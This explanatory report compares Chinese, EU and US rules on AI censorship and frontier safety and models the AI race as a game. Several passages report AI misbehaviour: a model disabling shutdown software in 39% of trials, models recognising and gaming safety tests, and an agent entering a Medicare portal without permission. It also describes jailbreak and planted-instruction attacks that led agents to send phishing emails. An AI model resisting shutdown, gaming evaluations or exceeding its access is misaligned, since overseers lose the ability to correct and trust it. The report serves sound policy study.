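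The audits would take hundreds of human inspectors several months. Many of them would notice who was on the list, and any of them could talk to a journalist, work slowly or resign. An obedient AI system could finish the audits in days without telling anyone. This would weaken the check that defenders of obedience would point to, which is that voters can punish the minister. Voters would first have to find out what the minister did, and the AI system would have replaced the inspectors most likely to tell them.

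A model that can refuse would do better only in some cases. A rule to follow the law doesn't help, because the order is lawful. Forethought also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests, which would cover an order that openly mentions the opposition. But the minister could send the names without saying where they came from, or split them across thousands of requests. Forethought acknowledges that models usually know less about the situation than people do and are easier to fool. Some misuse also becomes visible only across many sessions.

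Refusal could also block legitimate work. A fraud unit that suspects criminals of laundering money through political donations might need to check the same people's taxes. The model might not be able to tell from a single request whether it came from the fraud unit or the minister.

The donors would probably be safest if the model refused a few published kinds of flagrantly abusive orders and kept records that the minister can't delete. If someone tells the model to audit the opposition, it should decline. If it receives an unexplained list, it should do the work and record who asked. An independent auditor or a court should see that record. Forethought recommends such logging and review for uses that could be either legitimate or abusive. Records replace only part of what human inspectors provided, since they are useless unless someone independent reads them.

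This is a serious limitation in China, where people have no clear way to reach an independent judge. Chinese models often refuse to help a citizen with a petition, but the content rules don't require them to refuse an official who asks for a list of its signers.

### Tools that also suit a censor

Ball and Hackemann argue that people who develop alignment methods are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, because the methods work equally well for any purpose. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a censor could use the same method with a different list. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator asks companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. That range is at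 least ten times the minimum in the published standard.

Progress in alignment can also make censorship harder to escape. One of Cywiński's most effective methods of getting around it was to put 16 ordinary questions with truthful answers before a sensitive one. Such tricks, known as jailbreaks, also help people who want instructions for a weapon. Ball and Hackemann describe, but don't share, a libertarian view that working jailbreaks protect freedom much as virtual private networks do for people under internet censorship. A training method that made models immune to jailbreaks would probably be as effective at stopping them from contradicting the official history of 1989 as at stopping them from explaining how to make nerve gas.

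Ball and Hackemann themselves acknowledge that the same methods prevent severe harm. They point to reported suicides after conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, and to the help that a model without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. The potential harm also grows as AI systems act with less supervision. They conclude that alignment research should continue, with more disclosure of what developers train models to do, independent audits, and enough competition that users can choose another model. Sceptics add that a government can censor without alignment by banning the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones.

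The reply is a convincing argument against stopping the research. Chinese developers already have methods that work well enough for their regulator, so stopping now would do little for their users and leave everyone less protected against dangerous models. But it doesn't address the complaint that outsiders rarely know what a model has been trained to withhold. Disclosure would help where the law can compel it, but a censoring government has no reason to require it.

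Some alignment research can also be used to counter censorship. One alignment method, honesty training, uncovered Qwen's hidden facts without needing any examples about China. But people in China who use the model only through a company's app can't apply this method.

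## How do safety duties on frontier developers differ between countries?

The European Union and several American states legally require developers to take some precautions against severe AI risks. China's official guidance covers a wide range of such risks, but most of what Chinese developers do about biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control is voluntary. The US federal government also relies mainly on developers' promises, which complicates President Trump's claim that China has no restrictions comparable to American ones.

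### China's guidance and its few duties

TC260, the committee behind the content tests, also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and stresses that the framework isn't binding. Its drafters worried that terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and they advised developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. They also suggested leaving final decisions to humans and building in circuit breakers for extreme situations to guard against loss of control.

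Some of the advice is thin. The drafters recognised that criminals could turn open-weight models into "malicious models", but they advised only assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens version 2.0 to an instruction manual and counts more than 30 measures in its safety guidelines, such as the ability to restore an earlier version of a model. The framework sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

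TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September. Its preface describes a leap in automated cyberattacks and raises the possibility of self-improving AI developing beyond human control. It has a new appendix on agents, which OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, compares to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when its work ends. The framework also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk, and few people outside China would classify them that way.

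China's internet regulator guided the drafting of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so companies have some reason to follow even optional advice. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Their early examples are standards for labelling AI-generated content, which is closer to the regulator's traditional work than testing for biological risk is.

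Chinese officials have similar priorities. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI. In etnet's summary, threats to political security came first and cyberattacks second, and neither biological weapons nor loss of control had its own item. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did call for stronger safeguards against loss of control the day after version 3.0 appeared, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" as applied to AI in Chinese literature, and a legal duty would need one.

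In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. No regulator enforces these commitments, which are to test models for severe threats by simulating attacks on the models, set up safety teams, and be open about what the models can and can't do.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more exact framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. When the laboratory tested models that year, none crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those results are now old. Other developers are not required to follow the framework.

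Outsiders can check little of this. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies. It found them for 31 releases (3.6%), only nine of which had results by launch, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis didn't count a result for a company's main model as covering its smaller versions. It warned that the lack of a published result doesn't prove that a model wasn't tested. The report gives no matching figure for American companies, so it can't show how unusual the Chinese ones are.

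Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville also describes how Zhipu (now Z.ai) posted a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model. The list later disappeared from the company's website, where the company now says that future findings will appear in state databases.

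| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | Voluntary |
| Industry commitments of December 2024 | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework | Voluntary |
| Publishing results of severe-risk tests | Voluntary |
| Reporting serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | Binding |

### The EU's duties and the Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk since August 2025. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This number is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a fragment of text), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,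 so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations, a third of the threshold. An efficient developer can therefore build a strong model without triggering the presumption. The European Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Developers who publish a model's weights are not exempt. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

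The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides it for companies that choose to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

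The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the company compares its test results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it may not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five.

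Letting companies define acceptable risk is an obvious weakness, since a company in a hurry can set a lenient limit. The AI Office can challenge the limit, though, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work much better against a chatbot on a company's servers than against weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. (The Act's national-security exclusion puts purely military systems out of reach.)

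### American states and a White House promise

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack largely on its own, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

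A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising the results of its assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The Chinese content rules and most other laws do not cover such models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

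SB 53 makes companies state their own rules and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk or give an official the power to approve a model, so much depends on how closely the state reads what companies send it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect other states and countries.

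New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California added further AI laws in September 2026, and Illinois has a frontier safety measure, SB 315. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

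The US federal government has asked developers for promises instead. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, every company that trains or deploys frontier models should have internal controls that keep the technology working as intended, according to Xinhua's *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026). According to American press reports, it also provides for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

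Voluntary restraint can still have large effects. At the end of September, as Xinhua also reports, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety standards. No American law required that decision. But voluntary disclosure can leave governments uninformed for months. Also in September, Australia's government said it had only just learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had entered a Medicare data portal without permission in June.

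The elections of 3 November haven't changed federal duties, because the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, much as they already do for nuclear facilities. Each level would require certain safeguards, which independent examiners working inside the companies would check. If Congress adopted this proposal, American developers would face closer supervision than SB 53 provides.

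### One model, three releases

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a chatbot model using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company has signed the European code and plans to offer the model to the public in Beijing, Brussels and California on the same day in December 2026. In the company's own tests, the model guides beginners through some steps of growing a dangerous virus, and in one trial it disables a program meant to shut it down.

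| | Beijing | Brussels | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company test? | The 31 listed risks, mostly about content | Systemic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The catastrophic risks, by methods the company chooses |
| Who sees the results? | The internet regulator | The AI Office | The public, in summary |
| What can stop the release? | The regulator, by not accepting the filing | The company's own risk limit, which the AI Office can challenge | The company's own decision |

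In Beijing, the company has to show that the model refuses forbidden requests and answers permitted ones. A plain request for help making a virus would probably be forbidden, so the assessor might well try it. But no published Chinese rule requires a test before release of how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals, and none requires a test of whether it resists shutdown. If the model's answers on politics are good enough, the company could file a satisfactory report without mentioning that the model can help make a virus or that it resists shutdown. Officials who heard about the virus finding could still delay the launch, since they have wide discretion.

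In the EU, the company can't omit the findings. It has to assess both risks, explain to the AI Office why it considers them acceptable, and describe its safeguards. It doesn't need the office's permission to launch the model, but if the explanation is poor, the European Commission can investigate and restrict the model after launch. The maximum fine would be about $60 million.

In California, the company has to summarise its risk assessments in public and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The shutdown trial probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident, because the law leaves out deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. The same behaviour in ordinary use could count if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company could legally release the model immediately after making its disclosures, as long as its own framework allowed it.

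If the training run used only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the model would still fall under the European presumption but not under SB 53. The Chinese filing requirement has no compute threshold, so it would apply either way.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Because Chinese developers publish few safety results, much of the public evidence about their models comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies. It also tested whether the models could be misused.

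The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions where agents would come across them during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment.

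CAISI is an interested party. It published these results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates", and Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to study models from countries the plan treats as adversaries. This may influence which tests CAISI runs and which results it headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Its later report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is more restrained and includes a mathematics test on which the Chinese model beat OpenAI's GPT-5. The CAISI scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

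| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI also measured political slant. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These results are useful, but they don't show whether the model could help with a weapon.

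CAISI assessed the newer Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The model also attempted an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

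The results are preliminary and come from few tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders. But K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test shows what each model can do, not what an ordinary customer would get.

Not every Chinese developer did as poorly as DeepSeek. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, although it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did. Biology is a reasonable worry because DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology knowledge on which people averaged 22.6%, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours tougher policy on China. However, growing a virus takes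 much more than doing well on a written test.

### Checking CAISI against other tests

CAISI's estimates of general ability are fairly close to those from outside government. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the research group Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a gap of only about 3%, but this is a gap in performance, and a few points on a benchmark can correspond to several months of work.

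There is less Chinese evidence to compare with CAISI's safety results. The best comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, which ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. It took no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials, compared with 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

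Fangcun measured different things from CAISI, so its results neither confirm nor refute the 94% figure. They do show that a Chinese group can publish unflattering results about a leading Chinese developer, and that American officials aren't the only people who find weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

Both sets of tests may fail to show how a model behaves in normal use. Fangcun thought the model often recognised that it was being tested, and might act differently otherwise. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly matching American ones within a few months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The committee wants Americans to use fewer Chinese models, but the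 limitation applies to American models as well, and it weakens any law that relies on such tests.

### Is China unregulated?

Trump's claim is wrong if it means that Chinese developers face few restrictions. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company can offer a general chatbot to the mainland public, and the US has no similar requirement. The claim is much more accurate for severe risks, because China has no published equivalent of the EU's duty to assess whether a model could help make a biological weapon, or of SB 53's duty to publish the results.

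Even on severe risks, China differs little from the US federal government. The American duties come from the states, and the White House has tried to remove state AI laws and offered a voluntary accord in their place. If Trump succeeded, the two national governments would have fairly similar rules on severe risks. China would have detailed guidance and company promises, and the United States would have shorter promises.

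China could probably tighten its rules faster than the EU or California. Its regulator already receives a report before a public launch and can hold up the service, which the AI Office and California's emergency office can't do. Adding tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and resistance to shutdown would require a new section in the standard and people who can run the tests. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin suggest moving the rules on security assessments into higher-level law when the time is right. The comprehensive law that officials promised in November could do that.

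For now, a successful filing in China is good evidence that a chatbot won't call for the overthrow of the Communist Party, but it does little to show that the chatbot can't help someone break into a hospital's network.

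## Do unequal safety rules make the competition more dangerous?

A country that requires its developers to spend time on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted this point in a September 2026 essay that otherwise argued for slower development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his view that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese companies, because after that projects linked to the Communist Party would pull ahead.

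*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a mathematical game. The game is far simpler than the real competition, but it shows which facts and beliefs make a race dangerous, and its rules are easy to change for one side only.

### A race in which caution costs speed

In the game, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

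A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster if e is 1. μ reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by skimping on safety when μ is large.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is somewhat realistic, because developers know their own budgets but not how hard the remaining problems are. If all n teams choose the same safety level, s, each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

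- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. An extra win is worth s to the team and replaces a rival's win worth s(1 − e), so the team gains the difference, which is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams have no reason to change their safety levels when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

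With two teams and μ = 1, the formula becomes s = 1/(2e), up to a maximum of 1:

| Enmity (e) | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the last row, each team wins half the time, and half of those wins are disasters, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. Both would be better off if both chose complete safety, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.5. With three teams and e = 1, safety falls to a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

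### Whom would the rival's AI serve?

Enmity connects this game to the laws on what models may say and whom developers must help. Enmity (e) would be low for an American official who expects a Chinese company's AI to cure diseases and enrich people in Hangzhou. It is close to 1 if the official expects the AI to carry out the Party's wishes around the world. If both sides come to see each other this way, two teams that would have been completely safe at e = 0.5 face an even chance of disaster, although neither has become less skilled. Chinese officials can have similar fears about American developers after watching the Pentagon demand that they allow all lawful uses of their models.

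A chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is poor evidence of what a much more powerful Chinese AI would do. The legal duty to help the intelligence services is a better reason for these fears, because it could apply to any AI that a Chinese company builds. But a fear can raise e whether or not it is well founded, so a content rule can make the race more dangerous even if it doesn't make any model more dangerous.

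### A rule for one team only

Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose its own safety level. Suppose instead that a law requires complete safety from team A, while team B knows about the law and can choose any level. As before, μ is 1, and e is 1 for both teams.

If B chooses safety s, it has a head start of 1 − s. A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than that, which happens with probability s²/2, so B wins with probability 1 − s²/2. B benefits only if it wins without causing a disaster, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2). This is highest when s is the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82. B then wins two-thirds of the time, and about 18% of those wins end in disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is about 12%.

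| Rule | Safety of A and B | Chance of disaster | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| A must be completely safe, and B knows | 1 and 0.82 | 12% | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| A must be completely safe, but B doesn't know | 1 and 0.5 | 44% | 1/8 | 0.13 |
| Both must be completely safe | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The law reduces A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3, but A is better off overall because its wins no longer end in disaster. B also becomes more careful, although no law requires it to, because it will probably win and so has more to lose from a disaster. In this version of the game, a rule for one team is more dangerous than the same rule for both, but much less dangerous than no rule.

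A gains because B sees the law before choosing. Complete safety would never be A's best choice at this level of enmity if both teams chose at the same moment. If B doesn't know about the law, or doesn't believe that A will obey it, and keeps its safety at 0.5, A expects only half of what it would get with no rule (third row of the table). A government that binds its own developers therefore has a strong interest in letting its rivals check that it has done so.

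### Which assumptions matter most?

One-sided rules put A at a greater disadvantage when cutting corners matters more than skill. If μ is 0.5 instead of 1, the law still reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 19%. But A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 15%, and its expected payoff rises only slightly.

Extreme enmity can reverse the result. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. When the calculation includes these values, the law leaves A worse off once e exceeds about 1.2. Someone who would rather risk losing control of AI than let Beijing have it safely can therefore oppose one-sided rules without contradiction. This position is extreme, since the disaster would presumably hit Americans too.

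The game also assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Real safety work can reduce it by much less, and some of it improves the product, since customers don't want agents that delete their files. Existing laws also require far less than complete safety. California's disclosure duties probably take very little of a large developer's time, so they seem unlikely to decide a race with China, although a duty to delay a model for six months could.

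### When both sides know who is ahead

Governments have some idea of which country is ahead, and this changes the result. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore won't try to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

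With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a law required the leader to be completely safe, the rival would overtake it with a safety of almost 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall to about 20%, but the leader would certainly lose, and its expected payoff would drop from 0.2 to zero. Amodei is right here about the limit on slowing down, because a leader can be completely safe without losing only if its lead is at least as large as e.

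This calculation uses the rival's enmity, so if an American company is ahead, how safely it can proceed depends partly on how bad the Chinese government thinks an American victory would be.

Knowing who is ahead can also make the race more dangerous. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. At e = 1, the leader's safety therefore also averages a third, and the chance of disaster is two-thirds, compared with half when nobody knows anyone's capability. This is mainly a problem when the race is close. A leader who learned from a test that its lead was very large could take more care.

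### How far behind are Chinese models?

The American lead is probably between six and nine months, but it varies with the test. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the questions it answers correctly, and used this method to put the lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro at eight months. The tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a lead of about two months. Some of CAISI's tests weren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them.

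CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found smaller gaps. GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it was similar to a Claude model released four months before it.

Opinions about the gap between Chinese and American AI change faster than the gap does. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of web design and coding when it was released in July, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 ranked third in the world on a broad index that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the same index, against 65 for the best American one.

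Qian argues that measurements like these do little to reassure Americans. People in Washington said they wanted a larger lead so that the US could comfortably slow down, but none could say how large it had to be. Many worried about other Chinese advantages, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but electricity is of limited use without advanced chips. Qian also cites research showing that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

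In the game, a lead is sufficient if it is at least as large as the rival's enmity. Nobody can measure the lead or the enmity in months, so the game can't settle the argument in Washington. But it explains why a lead that seemed sufficient last year may not seem sufficient now. If Americans come to believe that Beijing would take more risks to avoid losing, they need a larger lead to be equally safe.

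The game also predicts that American developers would cut safety when their lead seemed to disappear. Events in the months after Kimi K3 don't fit this prediction well. Amodei published his essay on slowing down in September, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds at the end of that month. This may be partly because K3 had slipped down the rankings by then. New evidence of danger can also make a company more careful, even in a close race. The game leaves out such evidence because each team chooses its level of safety only once.

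### Widening the lead with chip controls

In November 2026 the US government tried to widen its lead. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, due to take effect on 19 November, that covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Suppliers also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American.

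The controls may already be having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. Chinese alternatives are much weaker. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform about two quadrillion operations a second in its fastest mode, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running a model.

Amodei supports keeping the lead large because it gives democracies room to slow down. In the game, this works if the controls increase the lead by a larger proportion than the rival's enmity. As an invented example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and the rival's enmity is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.36 and the enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.45, and the leader has to take more risk despite being further ahead.

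It isn't clear how much the controls have raised enmity in this sense. China's foreign ministry called them "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The day after those statements, Xi Jinping hugged Donald Trump at Shenzhen airport. But e depends on what Beijing expects to happen if American AI wins, which is different from anger over trade or friendship between presidents. A policy designed to keep China short of computing power gives Beijing some reason to expect the worst.

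American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the Commerce Department's review of some chip exports to China. Beijing can't easily tell whether November's rule is permanent. Some of the pressure for stricter controls comes from domestic politics, and an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* expects Democrats to push for them once the new Congress sits in January 2027.

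### Learning from the leader's answers

In the game, each team's capability is independent of the others', but Chinese developers may get part of theirs from American models. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress comes from distillation.

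If the agencies are right, slowing down hurts the United States less than Amodei fears. A company that learns from the leader's answers can come close to the leader but will find it hard to overtake, and it has less to copy when the leader slows down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse on cyberattacks than on other tasks. One possible reason is that American models usually refuse to help with such attacks, which would leave an imitator with few examples to learn from.

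The same habit makes a lead harder to keep, so American companies have been trying to stop it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers now often hide the reasoning their models write before answering. Hiding the reasoning probably slows imitators down, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking it for signs of dangerous behaviour.

A model distilled from a leading one doesn't necessarily have the same safeguards. Its developer can leave refusals out of the training examples, and GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards on biology than the American models that CAISI tested. If a country's developers slow down to add safeguards that rivals leave out, the delay protects only the people who use that country's models.

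### A promise to pause

Competition has already changed one company's safety policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it couldn't make the model adequately safe, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

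The new policy closely resembles the game with known capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But Anthropic's nearest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are American, so it would have faced much the same pressure if China had no AI companies. A federal law that bound all three could remove the domestic part of that pressure without any agreement with Beijing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this kind of pressure in a game between two firms that can change their speed at any time. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is for both to race at full speed forever. The firms are more likely to slow down when safety research progresses faster, when outrunning it is more dangerous, and when they are more patient. But they may still race even if safety research moves nearly as fast as AI development. If this is right, a company that wants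 to keep its promise to pause needs some assurance about its competitors as well as good safety researchers.

### Would a state that prizes control be careful anyway?

Some people think the Chinese government will be cautious about AI whatever its rivals do. A government that won't let a chatbot criticise its leaders is unlikely to want an AI that nobody can switch off, and the Communist Party has more to lose than most governments if it loses control of the country's computers. If they are right, China doesn't need American example or pressure to take loss of control seriously.

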